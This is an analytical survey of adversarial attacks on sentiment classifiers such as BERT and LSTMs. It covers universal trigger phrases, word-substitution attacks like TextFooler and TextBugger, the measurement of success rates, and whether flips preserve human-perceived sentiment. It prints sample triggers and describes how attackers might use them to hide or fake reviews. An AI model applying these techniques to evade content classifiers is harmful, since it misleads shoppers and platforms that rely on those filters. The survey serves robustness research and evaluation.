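In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) start with a phrase such as "the the the" placed before each review in a batch from one class. They use the target classifier's gradients to estimate which replacement words would most increase the score for the wrong label, test the best candidates, and repeat until the phrase stops improving. They exclude words in a sentiment lexicon to avoid trivial solutions, such as putting "amazing" before a complaint.

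For an LSTM trained on SST-2, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Another attack used a four-character nonsense word against a model with ELMo word vectors, which depend on the surrounding sentence. Its results were almost the same for positive and negative reviews.

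Such triggers are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used a text generator to find more natural ones, also without words from a sentiment lexicon. Its three-word triggers were "but neither the" for positive reviews and "combined energy efficiency" for negative ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) filtered candidates by part of speech and by plausibility under a language model, but allowed sentiment words.

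The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies in the three papers. They are net rates, because a trigger can also make the target correctly label a review it had mislabelled.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, positive / negative | Success on positive | Success on negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, LSTM, three words | 86.2% / 86.6% | 66.2% | 72.7% |
| Wallace and colleagues, ELMo, four characters | 89.1% / 90.1% | 42.2% | 42.1% |
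| Song and colleagues, three words | 89.0% / 82.6% | 51.7% | 75.8% |
| Song and colleagues, eight words | 89.0% / 82.6% | 69.7% | 89.6% |
| Wallace's method rerun by Song and colleagues, three words | 89.0% / 82.6% | 78.7% | 89.0% |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues, three words | 91.0% / 89.3% | about 96% | 86.4% |

Negative reviews were easier to flip in four of the six rows, but Arockiaraj and colleagues found positive reviews easier to flip. One of their triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that starts with those words and then praises the film is at best mixed, so the changed label may be justified.

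Each row depends on a single phrase in each direction, and finding a good one takes a lot of luck. Song and colleagues generated 256 candidates for the eight-word trigger against negative reviews. The candidates reduced the target's accuracy to 23% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the one they selected reduced it to 8.6%. Their eight-word trigger for positive reviews was slightly less effective than their five-word one, although a longer phrase should give the search more options. A gap of a few points between the classes could therefore disappear if someone repeated the search.

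### Different substitutions for each direction

A word-substitution attack can also treat positive and negative reviews separately. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) ran a modified version of TextFooler on IMDB reviews and recorded which substitutions helped to flip a label, with one list for each class. Their attack checks how the target classifier labels a review, chooses the matching list, and applies the highest-scoring substitutions first.

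The two lists have little in common, even when one is reversed. Enhos and colleagues reversed the substitutions in the positive-to-negative list, so that, for example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" would become replacing "brainy" with "brilliant". They then compared the reversed list with the negative-to-positive list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap was only 5.37%. If each list had 1,000 substitutions, they would share about 102.

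Enhos and colleagues attribute this partly to rare words. Few negative reviews contain "brainy", so an attack can seldom replace it. Their other figures suggest a further reason, which is that some substitutions probably work because the new word is unfamiliar to the target or does not fit the sentence. The positive-to-negative list had a slightly larger overlap, 6.35%, with its own reversal, meaning that swapping A for B and swapping B for A sometimes both helped to turn positive reviews negative. This would be strange if substitutions worked only by making a review sound less favourable. The paper does not give the overlap between the two lists without reversal.

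Enhos and colleagues do not report success rates by class either, but their two rates must be close. Their best overall rate was 99.70% on a sample of 1,000 reviews. Even if all the failures were in one class of about 500, the success rate for that class would still be about 99.4%. The attack therefore succeeds nearly every time in both directions, although each direction needs different words. Lower overall rates allow a larger difference between the classes. If the classes are the same size, an overall rate of 80% could mean 100% on one class and 60% on the other, and a rate of 50% could mean 100% and 0%.

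### Why one class may be easier to flip

An attack may succeed more often on one class because the classifier favours the other label. If a classifier tends to label borderline reviews positive, many of the negative reviews it gets right will be close to the boundary, and a small change will be enough to flip their predicted label. The LSTM that Song and colleagues attacked fits this explanation. It mislabelled 17.4% of negative reviews and 11.0% of positive ones, and their triggers were more successful on negative reviews. The ELMo model did not strongly favour either label, and the triggers' success rates on the two classes were nearly equal.

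Other results do not fit this explanation. Wallace and colleagues' first LSTM was almost equally accurate on both classes, but negative reviews were still easier to flip. Song and colleagues also tried random phrases from their text generator on their LSTM. The best three-word phrase out of 256 flipped 38.8% of positive reviews and only 19.1% of negative ones, the opposite of what the LSTM's lean would suggest. Triggers built on BERT were also more effective against the LSTM on positive reviews. A lean may contribute to the gap, but the same target can be weaker on either class depending on the attack. To measure the contribution directly, a researcher could move the cut-off between the two labels until the target is equally accurate on both classes, and then repeat the attack.

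Vocabulary is another possible reason for the difference in success rates. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang et al. (2017) looked for the words that most influenced a convolutional network's labels for product reviews. These included "great", "easy", "good" and "excellent" in positive reviews, and "not", "problem", "slow" and "annoying" in negative ones. General words of praise have many near-synonyms, whereas complaints often name a particular fault, so substitution attacks might succeed more easily on positive reviews.

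However, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compared several word-substitution attacks and found that only 16% to 23% of the words they replaced had a sentiment value in a standard lexicon. The share did not differ significantly between successful and failed attempts. A lexicon misses words that express sentiment only in context, but these figures still make it doubtful that synonyms for praise words explain much of the gap.

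For triggers, the list of excluded words may matter more. When Song and colleagues reran Wallace's method, it produced "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews. "Riveting" is praise for a film, but it was missing from the list. If a list misses more useful positive words than negative ones, negative reviews will seem easier to flip. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran the same method with sentiment words allowed, and its success rates were almost equal on positive (90.6%) and negative (89.5%) reviews. They attacked a different trained classifier, so this comparison is only suggestive.

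Negation could make either positive or negative reviews easier to flip. Classifiers often treat "not" as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker can add it without making the review less favourable. In a positive review of a music player, Liang and colleagues replaced "different from" with "not" in a remark about composers and artists, and the target's prediction went from 83.9% positive to 92.0% negative. Negative reviews are harder to attack this way, because removing "not" from "not worth the money" changes what the reviewer said. Attacks that skip stop words may also be unable to change "not" and "no", since many stop-word lists include them. Both points suggest that positive reviews should be easier to flip, but in most of the trigger results negative reviews were easier. "Not" was also among the ten most influential words for positive reviews, so its effect is not confined to one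 class. A proper test would compare success rates on reviews with and without negation in each class.

The best evidence that the attacker's objective affects which class is easier to flip comes from Xu and colleagues' experiments, which used the same type of data and the same target throughout. The first version of their generator flipped almost only negative reviews. When they trained it with label smoothing and counter-fitted vectors, positive reviews became easier to flip, with accuracy at 66.5% on positive reviews and 86.7% on negative ones. Because the target stayed the same, a fixed property of it can't explain both results.

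This explanation applies mainly to attacks that learn from many reviews at once, because only they can increase success on one class at the expense of the other. TextFooler attacks each review individually, so it gains nothing from such a trade-off. The search for a universal trigger handles each direction separately, and the gaps in the table above are all much smaller than the gap for Xu and colleagues' first generator. But each of their generators appears only once in the results, so it is unclear how often the same training objective would produce the same imbalance.

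### When only one direction matters

Many real attackers want to flip only one class. A seller who wants to hide complaints needs the classifier to label negative reviews as positive, and a competitor trying to damage the seller needs the reverse. In the running example, the success rate is 91.3% for the seller's attack and 68.2% for the competitor's, so the overall rate of 80% is too low for one and too high for the other.

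The choice of rate also affects which attack looks better. Xu and colleagues' balanced loss was a clear improvement if the goal is similar success rates on positive and negative reviews, but it made the attack much worse for a seller who wants to hide complaints. If clean accuracy on negative reviews was about 96.8%, the success rate on them fell from about 71% to 19%. The seller would prefer the attack without the balanced loss, provided that people could still read its output as a complaint, but nobody checked whether they could.

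A study that tests attacks in only one direction should state the direction and attack only reviews of the relevant class. Running the same alterations on the other class is also useful because it can show whether the attack makes every review look positive. If it does, a company may be able to detect the attack by the words or phrases it keeps adding.

It can be hard to tell whether a study measured success on positive reviews, negative reviews or both. In *TEXTBUGGER*, for example, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) report a 100% success rate on IMDB against sentiment services from Amazon and Microsoft. Their attack, which misspells words or replaces them with similar ones, is described as untargeted, and both test sets as containing positive and negative reviews. They do not say that they left out positive reviews, but they give no success rates by class.

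Everything else they report about sentiment concerns negative reviews. In both of their example reviews, the classification changes from negative to positive. They plot the fall in confidence for the negative class, and the influential words they list are "bad", "awful", "stupid", "worst" and "terrible". The only failures they discuss are negative reviews that the attack could not get classified as positive.

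Li and colleagues probably attacked only negative reviews, or at least analysed only those. The strongest evidence is their comparison of sentiment scores before and after the attack. They say that it covers all the samples, including the failures, and that the scores became more positive overall. If they had attacked equal numbers of positive and negative reviews with similar success, one group's scores would have risen and the other's fallen, leaving the overall average about the same. Their 100% success rate is good evidence that a seller could have disguised complaints from these services, but it may not show whether a competitor could have disguised praise.

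## Which flips count as valid successes

The success rates so far count every flip, regardless of how the attack changed the review. If an attack changes "The service was great" to "The service was awful" and the target's label moves from positive to negative, the software records a success even though the new label is correct. A flip is valid only if the changed review also meets the third condition for an adversarial review, that human readers still see the original sentiment.

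The new word can be subtler than "awful". In *Elephant in the Room*, an evaluation of six attacks, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) give the example of replacing "good" with "tolerable". They argue that attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial without a rule against such swaps.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on an attack into four kinds and suggest how machines and people can check each.

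| Constraint | The altered review must | Check by machine | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | mean the same as the original | Cosine similarity between word vectors and between sentence vectors | Judges rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserve the meaning |
| Grammar | contain no new errors | A grammar checker counts the errors in both versions | Judges see both versions and say whether the changes introduced errors |
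| Overlap | share most of its characters or word sequences with the original | Edit distance or BLEU | None needed |
| Non-suspicion | look as if nobody has tampered with it | A classifier learns to tell real text from altered text | Judges see a shuffled mix and guess which texts a computer has altered |

TextFooler broke several of these rules when it attacked BERT on MR. It replaced "riveting" with "baffling", which changes the meaning, and turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. It also changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but which a reviewer would be unlikely to write.

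The constraints only approximate what matters for sentiment. "The pizza arrived cold" and "The soup arrived cold" mean different things, but both are complaints, so a strict rule on meaning can reject a flip even though the text's true sentiment is unchanged. A rule on word overlap can accept a flip that reversed the sentiment, because a review in which "great" has become "awful" shares nearly all its words with the original. In Xu and colleagues' tests on short Yelp reviews, a white-box word-replacement attack called HotFlip scored well on BLEU, but readers rated its output as poor paraphrases. Automatic fluency checks can also fail. A BERT model that Xu and colleagues tried, trained to recognise acceptable sentences, rated word salad as very acceptable.

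### Tightening the constraints on TextFooler

Morris and colleagues took 100 of TextFooler's successful alterations from each of three test sets. They showed each one beside its original, with the differences highlighted, and asked ten crowdworkers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the cut-off of 4 that Morris and colleagues chose as the point at which people on the whole agree.

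Morris and colleagues used two more surveys to choose stricter thresholds. In the first, workers judged whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. In the second, judges assessed reviews altered with that word threshold and sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They calculated sentence scores with a different encoder from TextFooler's, so 0.98 is not directly comparable with the values of ε in other studies. They also added LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, to reject substitutions that introduced errors.

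The table gives the results against BERT. Each of the last three rows shows the success rate with one of the new restrictions lifted and the other two kept.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original constraints | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, tightened constraints | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Alterations with new grammar errors, original constraints | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
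| Success rate, original constraints | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, tightened constraints | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Tightened, without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Tightened, without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Tightened, without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The success rate fell by more than 70 points on every test set, although the Yelp reviews still narrowly missed the cut-off of 4. On IMDB and Yelp, as on MR, the word threshold mattered most and the grammar check hardly mattered. Removing only the word threshold brought the success rate on IMDB back to 87.1%, slightly above the original attack's rate, with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. This is probably because IMDB reviews are long, so even a high sentence threshold lets most substitutions through.

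Some flips still met the tightened constraints. In one, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive, although no reader would see the edited sentence as praise for the film.

The tightened constraints block some harmless changes too, so the MR figures don't show that 76 of every 87 successes were invalid. For example, TextFooler had flipped the label of a negative review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The sentiment stayed much the same, but the tightened attack failed on that review. The judges also often disagreed with one another. With ten judges and five possible answers, the most popular answer got about five votes on average. The 10.6% is therefore the success rate of a cautious attack. To find out how many of the original attack's flips preserved the sentiment,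 researchers have to ask people about the sentiment itself.

### A rate that counts only valid flips

Let S be the number of flips, C the number of reviews that the target first labelled correctly, and v the share of flips that keep their original label according to human readers. The validity-adjusted success rate is

v × S / C

In the running example, the attack flipped 720 of 900 reviews. Jin and colleagues found that 92% of the time, people gave an MR sentence the same label before and after TextFooler altered it. If the same share applied here, about 662 of the 720 flips would be valid, and the success rate would fall from 80% to 73.6%.

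The other 58 flips count as failures and stay in the denominator. Removing them from both counts would give 662 / 842, or 78.6%, as if the attack had never tried those reviews. Counting them as failures also raises the after-attack accuracy from 18% to 23.8%, because the target was right about the 58 reviews whose sentiment really changed and so labelled 238 of the 1,000 correctly.

Researchers can estimate v from a sample, but the estimate adds uncertainty. If 92 of 100 sampled flips keep their label, the 95% Wilson interval for v runs from 85.0% to 95.9%, so the corresponding range for the adjusted success rate is 68% to 77%. The sample should also include flips in both directions. Suppose 88% of the 300 flipped positive reviews and 95% of the 420 flipped negative ones keep their labels. The overall share is still about 92%, but the adjusted success rates are 60.0% on positive reviews and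 86.7% on negative ones, so the gap between the classes grows from 23 points to 27.

Some attacks return several altered versions of each text, so the researcher must choose which ones to show annotators. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes attacks on financial sentiment classifiers that can produce up to 48 successful versions of one text, and an algorithm that picks a smaller representative set for annotators. Reporting the share of all versions that are valid could understate the threat, since an attacker needs only one that works.

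The adjusted rate can also understate how often a valid flip is possible when the attack returns only one version of each text. TextFooler stops as soon as it flips the label, even if the flip is invalid. If it rejected invalid flips and kept searching, it might find a valid one.

### Asking readers about the sentiment

The attack may not have caused all of the 8% disagreement in Jin and colleagues' study. Two native English speakers labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, and people also disagree about unaltered ones, particularly in MR, where some snippets do not support their labels. A study can allow for this by reporting how often readers give the original texts their intended labels. For TextBugger, the attack that misspells words, crowdworkers gave the intended label to 95.5% of unaltered texts and 94.9% of altered ones, so the misspellings made almost no difference.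 That sample included both film reviews and online comments that people labelled as toxic or harmless, so the figures do not measure sentiment alone.

Enhos and colleagues asked five teachers of English to label 100 sentences that their attack had altered. Of the 500 annotations, 22 matched the adversarial label and the other 95.6% matched the original. According to the paper, the teachers disagreed with the original label on different sentences. If no two of those 22 annotations were of the same sentence, a majority vote would give all 100 sentences their original label. The same survey could then yield a v of 95.6% or 100%, depending on whether the researcher counts annotations or sentences.

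A much larger survey, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had less favourable results. It covered nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and MR. Each of the 378 participants labelled five original and five altered texts. They correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of the altered texts, and the rate for altered texts varied widely between attacks.

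These differences can change which attack looks best. The table below shows each attack's share from Dyrmishi and colleagues multiplied by the success rate that Enhos and colleagues measured against BERT on IMDB. The results are rough estimates because the two studies used different targets and texts.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered texts that kept their label | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
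| SememePSO | 100.0% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 99.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| PWWS | 97.4% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| BAE | 55.3% | 55.4% | 30.6% |

SememePSO has the highest raw success rate but ranks fourth after the adjustment, while TextFooler moves from third to first. TextFooler's 85.9% was not statistically significantly different from the 88.8% for unaltered texts, so its substitutions may rarely change the sentiment people see.

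The source of the substitutes probably explains much of the variation. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to predict which words would fit at a given place in the sentence, and after "The food was", "awful" fits as well as "great". CLARE, which also takes its substitutes from a language model, scored only 55.4%. TextFooler instead uses word vectors designed to keep opposites apart.

If readers must choose between positive and negative, a result where about 50% of their answers match the original label is hard to interpret. It could mean that the attack reversed the sentiment of about half the texts, or that many texts made so little sense that readers guessed. Xu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by adding a "cannot tell" option. For the grey-box generator with the balanced loss, 80% of answers were "cannot tell" and 12% matched the original label. If readers had guessed at random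 instead of answering "cannot tell", about 52% of answers would have matched.

Xu and colleagues tested three attacks with readers and concluded that all three "cheat" to some degree by changing the real sentiment to fool the classifier. This was clearest on short Yelp reviews, which tend to express sentiment in a few strong words. TextFooler and HotFlip preserved the real sentiment best.

### Asking about meaning and natural wording

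TextFooler looks much better or worse depending on what people are asked.

| Question | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|
| Is the text positive or negative? (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 85.9% of answers gave the original label |
| Is the altered sentence similar to the original? (Jin and colleagues, MR) | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Do the changes preserve the meaning? (Morris and colleagues, MR) | 3.37 out of 5 |
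| Is this text real or computer-altered? (Morris and colleagues, MR) | 57% of answers identified altered texts as altered |

The second and third questions are similar but produced very different results. Jin and colleagues scored "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because the sentences share most of their words, even if one changed word alters the meaning. The two studies also attacked different classifiers, an LSTM and BERT, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole difference.

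The teachers who rated Enhos and colleagues' altered texts nearly always recognised the original sentiment, but they scored the similarity of the two versions at only 3.6 out of 5 and called the altered text "clunky" and "unnatural". The automatic similarity score was at least 0.94 for every version of the attack built on the target itself, and lowest for the versions that learned from earlier attacks. Those versions rewarded substitutions for flipping labels, regardless of how they changed the meaning, and the success rate rose from 98.5% to 99.7%.

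Whether readers notice an alteration is a separate question. The 57% in the table should be compared with the 18.6% of unaltered sentences that Morris and colleagues' judges also took for computer-altered ones. Overall, the judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and their accuracy fell to 58.8% under the tightened constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants identified 60.3% of altered texts across the nine attacks. Misspellings can be less conspicuous than odd synonyms, since real reviews contain them too. In the TextBugger survey, readers marked 30% of the errors the attack had added and 38% of those already in the texts.

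### How Adversarial GLUE filtered its examples

In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a benchmark of altered texts that people had checked. They also report a "curated" success rate, a validity-adjusted rate that counts only the flips that passed all their filters. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate was 95.4% and its curated rate was 9.0%. They conclude that around 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) repeats the 90% figure as a finding about attacks in general.

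Their own breakdown does not support that conclusion. The table shows what happened to the successful alterations of SST-2 sentences.

| Outcome | TextFooler | TextBugger | Average of five word-level attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed: did not also fool two other classifiers | 63.6% | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| Removed: changed more than 15% of the words | 11.1% | 22.4% | 16.0% |
| Removed: fewer than four of five annotators agreed | 10.6% | 2.3% | 8.1% |
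| Removed: annotators agreed on a different label | 5.4% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Kept | 9.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

The first two filters removed about three quarters of TextFooler's flips before any annotator saw them. A flip can be valid even if it doesn't fool a second classifier. Annotators approved 37% of the TextFooler flips they saw and 78% of the TextBugger flips.

Even 37% is far below the 85.9% and 92% from the other TextFooler studies. Part of the gap comes from requiring at least four of five annotators to choose the correct label. Annotators labelled 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly, so if their mistakes were independent, about 9% of those sentences would also fail this requirement. The first filter probably explains more of the gap. An alteration that fools three classifiers is more likely to have actually changed the sentiment, so the annotators may have seen an unusually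 bad selection.

Some of the flips that passed were not well written. One approved sentence calls an idea "far smaller funny than the original", where the reviewer wrote "less funny". The sentence is ungrammatical but still recognisably a complaint.

### Language models as judges

Human surveys are slow, so researchers have begun to use language models to check altered texts. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports evaluations by people and by GPT-4. Its attack, which also uses a language model to choose substitutes, did better than earlier attacks in both. In *S1-Evo* (2026), which is not about sentiment, three language models judged that 96.75% of 400 successful attacks had left the correct answer unchanged. Such checks matter more when validity is part of the definition of success, as in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which covers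 attacks against language models used as classifiers and counts a text as adversarial only if it keeps the original meaning.

For sentiment, the judge is itself a sentiment classifier, and the altered words may fool it too. If it classifies an altered complaint as praise, it will label the sentiment as changed and reject a valid flip. The adjusted success rate would then be too low, particularly if the judge and the target are closely related models. Showing the judge the original review might prevent some of these mistakes, but it could also bias the judge toward giving the altered version the original's sentiment. It is sensible to have people label a sample of the same reviews, including some unaltered ones, and to report how often the judge's labels match theirs.

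### When the attacker does not need fluent text

Requiring fluent text may be unrealistic, because many real attackers would not care about awkward wording. Morris and colleagues accept this for some cases, such as pirated PDFs. People who download one know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can read it.

The closest equivalent for reviews is a customer whose complaint a shop would automatically hide. If the customer can rewrite the complaint so that the classifier labels it positive, other shoppers will see it and understand it, even if the wording is clumsy. For this threat, a flip is valid if readers still recognise a complaint, so the surveys about sentiment give the relevant value of v. TextFooler's 10.6% success rate on MR under the tightened constraints would make the classifier look much safer than it is.

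Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural text poses little threat when it has to convince a human reader, as fake news and phishing emails do. This applies to a competitor who posts invented complaints, which must read as negative to shoppers without arousing suspicion. The surveys probably overstate the risk of discovery, though, because participants were told to look for computer-altered text and ordinary shoppers are not.

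If nobody reads the reviews and the company only counts the labels, an attacker who can post freely doesn't need an adversarial attack, because they can get more positive labels by writing praise.

Invalid flips also cause problems for developers who add altered reviews to their classifier's training data under the original labels. Each invalid flip teaches the classifier something false, such as that "awful" is a positive word. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's alterations to BERT's training data for MR, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell slightly. It rose slightly when they instead added 825 alterations from the tightened attack.

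## How the choice of target classifier changes the rate

An attack's success rate depends on the target classifier because the label must flip for the attack to succeed. The same attack can succeed on every review against one classifier and fail on about one in seven against another. People judge whether the altered review keeps its sentiment, so that part of the test doesn't depend on the classifier.

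### One attack on three classifiers

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against a WordCNN, a WordLSTM and BERT on 1,000 examples from each test set. The success rates in the table are calculated from the classifiers' accuracies.

| Test set | Target | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | WordCNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 96.4% | 14.3% | 123 |
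| MR | WordLSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 96.2% | 14.9% | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | WordCNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 524 |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | WordCNN | 93.8% | 1.1% | 98.8% | 8.3% | 487 |
| Yelp | WordLSTM | 96.0% | 2.1% | 97.8% | 10.6% | 629 |
| Yelp | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |

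BERT was the hardest target on all three test sets, but the gap in attack success rate between it and the WordCNN ranged from 5.6 points on Yelp to 15.0 on IMDB. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of such differences. On unaltered IMDB reviews, BERT was only 1.1 points more accurate than the WordLSTM, yet under attack it labelled 13.6% of them correctly, compared with 0.3% for the WordLSTM.

When two success rates are both close to 100%, the numbers of words changed and queries used are more informative. In an average IMDB review, TextFooler changed about 8 words to fool the WordCNN, 11 to fool the WordLSTM and 13 to fool BERT. It also uses about one query per word for its initial ranking, whatever the target. Excluding those queries makes the relative difference between targets larger, with roughly 310 queries used to try replacements against the WordCNN and 920 against BERT.

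BERT's advantage may come mostly from its size and pretraining rather than its architecture. BERT has 110 million parameters and was pretrained on general text, whereas WordCNN and WordLSTM are much smaller and only their word vectors were pretrained. To measure the effect of architecture, researchers need to compare networks of similar size and training.

### Architecture, review length and training data

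In their evaluation of six attacks, Xu and colleagues trained three classifiers on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens: a convolutional network (CNN), a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads the text in both directions, and a BiLSTM with attention, which gives extra weight to words such as "awesome". They then attacked the classifiers with HotFlip, the white-box word-replacement attack, changing at most one word per review.

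| Target | Clean accuracy | After HotFlip changed one word | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 94.3% | 81.5% | 13.6% |
| BiLSTM | 96.6% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| BiLSTM with attention | 96.8% | 92.5% | 4.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks are generally more vulnerable than recurrent ones, but their TextFooler results show that this depends on the attack. The CNN's accuracy stayed at around 87% under every TextFooler setting they tried, while the same attack reduced the BiLSTM's accuracy to 70.8% and that of the BiLSTM with attention to 73.6%. One possible reason is that TextFooler accepts only near-synonyms as replacements, and these may not include the words that most disturb the CNN.

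The CNN result also differs sharply from that of Jin and colleagues, where TextFooler flipped 98.8% of a WordCNN's correct labels on Yelp reviews. Xu and colleagues' figures imply a success rate of about 8% for the same attack on the same type of network, also with Yelp reviews. Xu and colleagues used shorter reviews and allowed at most seven changed words, but the networks also differed.

Xu and colleagues next compared three sets of reviews, using a BiLSTM with attention each time. The last two columns give the success rate when each attack could change only one word.

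| Test set | Average length | Training reviews | Clean accuracy | HotFlip | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 22 words | 8,000 | 78.8% | 61.8% | 36.7% |
| Yelp, up to 50 tokens | 34 words | 407,000 | 96.8% | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| Yelp, up to 200 tokens | 82 words | 2 million | 97.9% | 7.3% | 4.2% |

Changing a single word cut accuracy on MR from 78.8% to 30.1% with HotFlip and to 49.9% with TextFooler. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the small training set. They also suggest that film reviews are more descriptive and express sentiment ambiguously, whereas restaurant reviews rely on blunt words such as "awful". Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate them. Training the same network on 8,000, 80,000 and 400,000 Yelp reviews and attacking all three versions with the same test reviews would help to do so.

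The evidence on length is mixed. HotFlip succeeded more often on the longer Yelp reviews, while TextFooler succeeded less often. Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that length helps both attacks, because a longer text is more likely to contain a vulnerable spot. They note that for a similar fall in accuracy, the altered reviews stayed closer to the originals when the reviews were longer. Some of that similarity follows from length alone, since changing one word alters a smaller share of an 82-word review than of a 34-word one. The target classifier for longer reviews also had five times as much training data. Xu and colleagues credited the training data when a third attack did worse on that classifier, although length had changed as well.

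### Why some targets resist better than others

Success rates differ between classifiers partly because of vocabulary. A word-level network such as a WordCNN has a fixed list of words and represents every other word with the same unknown-word token. If an attacker misspells "terrible", the network receives that token instead of a negative word. Xu and colleagues left out HotFlip's letter changes because those changes would mostly have measured how the targets handle unknown words. Rare synonyms can have a similar effect if they appeared too seldom in training for the network to learn their sentiment.

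BERT and newer language models split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces called tokens, so a misspelt word still gives them some information. However, altering a word can change the number of tokens, which moves every later token to a new position. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of language models' internal responses to altered text, notes that this affects its results for typos, changed words and synonyms. When a synonym swap flips a classifier's prediction, the change in tokens may therefore have contributed along with the new word.

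As a control, the same study replaces the token at each position its gradient-guided attack changes with a random one and compares the effects. Researchers could do the same with a sentiment classifier. If random words flipped nearly as many labels as the attack did, the classifier would be sensitive to almost any disturbance, and the success rate would be a poor measure of the attack.

A third factor is how far the review is from the boundary between the two labels. If p is the score for the true label, a convenient measure of this margin is

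m = ln(p / (1 − p))

The label flips when the margin m falls below zero. A review with a score of 0.55 has a margin of 0.20, and one with a score of 0.99 has a margin of 4.60. If each substitution lowered the margin by 0.8, the attack would need one substitution for the first review and six for the second. A classifier that gets many labels right by small margins is therefore easy to attack, which may partly explain why attacks on MR targets, with clean accuracies around 80%, succeeded so easily.

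But a high score doesn't guarantee robustness, because the margin matters only relative to how far a permitted change can move it. Suppose another classifier's margins are always twice as large. It gives the second review a score of 0.9999, but if each substitution also has twice the effect, six are still enough.

A longer review gives an attack more words to try, which raises its chance of success. If replacing any one word had an independent 2% chance of flipping the label, an attack would find a replacement that works 18% of the time with 10 words to try and 87% of the time with 100. But a longer review also contains more evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so each word tends to count for less. Against BERT, TextFooler changed about 3 words in an average MR sentence and 13 in an average IMDB review, and its success rate was slightly lower on IMDB.

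### What identifies a target

Thousands of different classifiers fit the description "BERT on IMDB", which gives only the type of network and the collection of reviews. Other researchers need more detail to repeat an attack.

| Detail | How it can change the success rate |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint (the exact saved version of the network) | Two training runs leave different reviews close to the boundary |
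| Training data | More reviews, or altered reviews among them, can make the target harder to fool |
| Preprocessing | Converting text to lower case or correcting spelling can undo an alteration |
| Truncation length | Changes beyond the point where the target stops reading have no effect |
| Compression | A smaller copy of a network may react differently to the same words |
| Clean accuracy | It determines how many reviews the attack tries, and helps others check that they have the same target |

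Jin and colleagues' BERT has 12 layers and ignores capitalization, so an attack that changed only capitalization would not affect it. Another study's BERT might have 24 layers and distinguish "bad" from "BAD". Word-level targets also vary. Jin and colleagues represented each word with 200 numbers, while *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a defence and tests it on a BiLSTM and a CNN, uses 300.

Truncation matters most on IMDB. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and developers often set a lower limit to save time. Truncating after 128 tokens removes more than half of an average IMDB review and may cut off the reviewer's final verdict. The attack then has fewer useful places to make changes, but it can also push a decisive phrase past the limit by adding words near the beginning or replacing a common word with a rare one that splits into several tokens.

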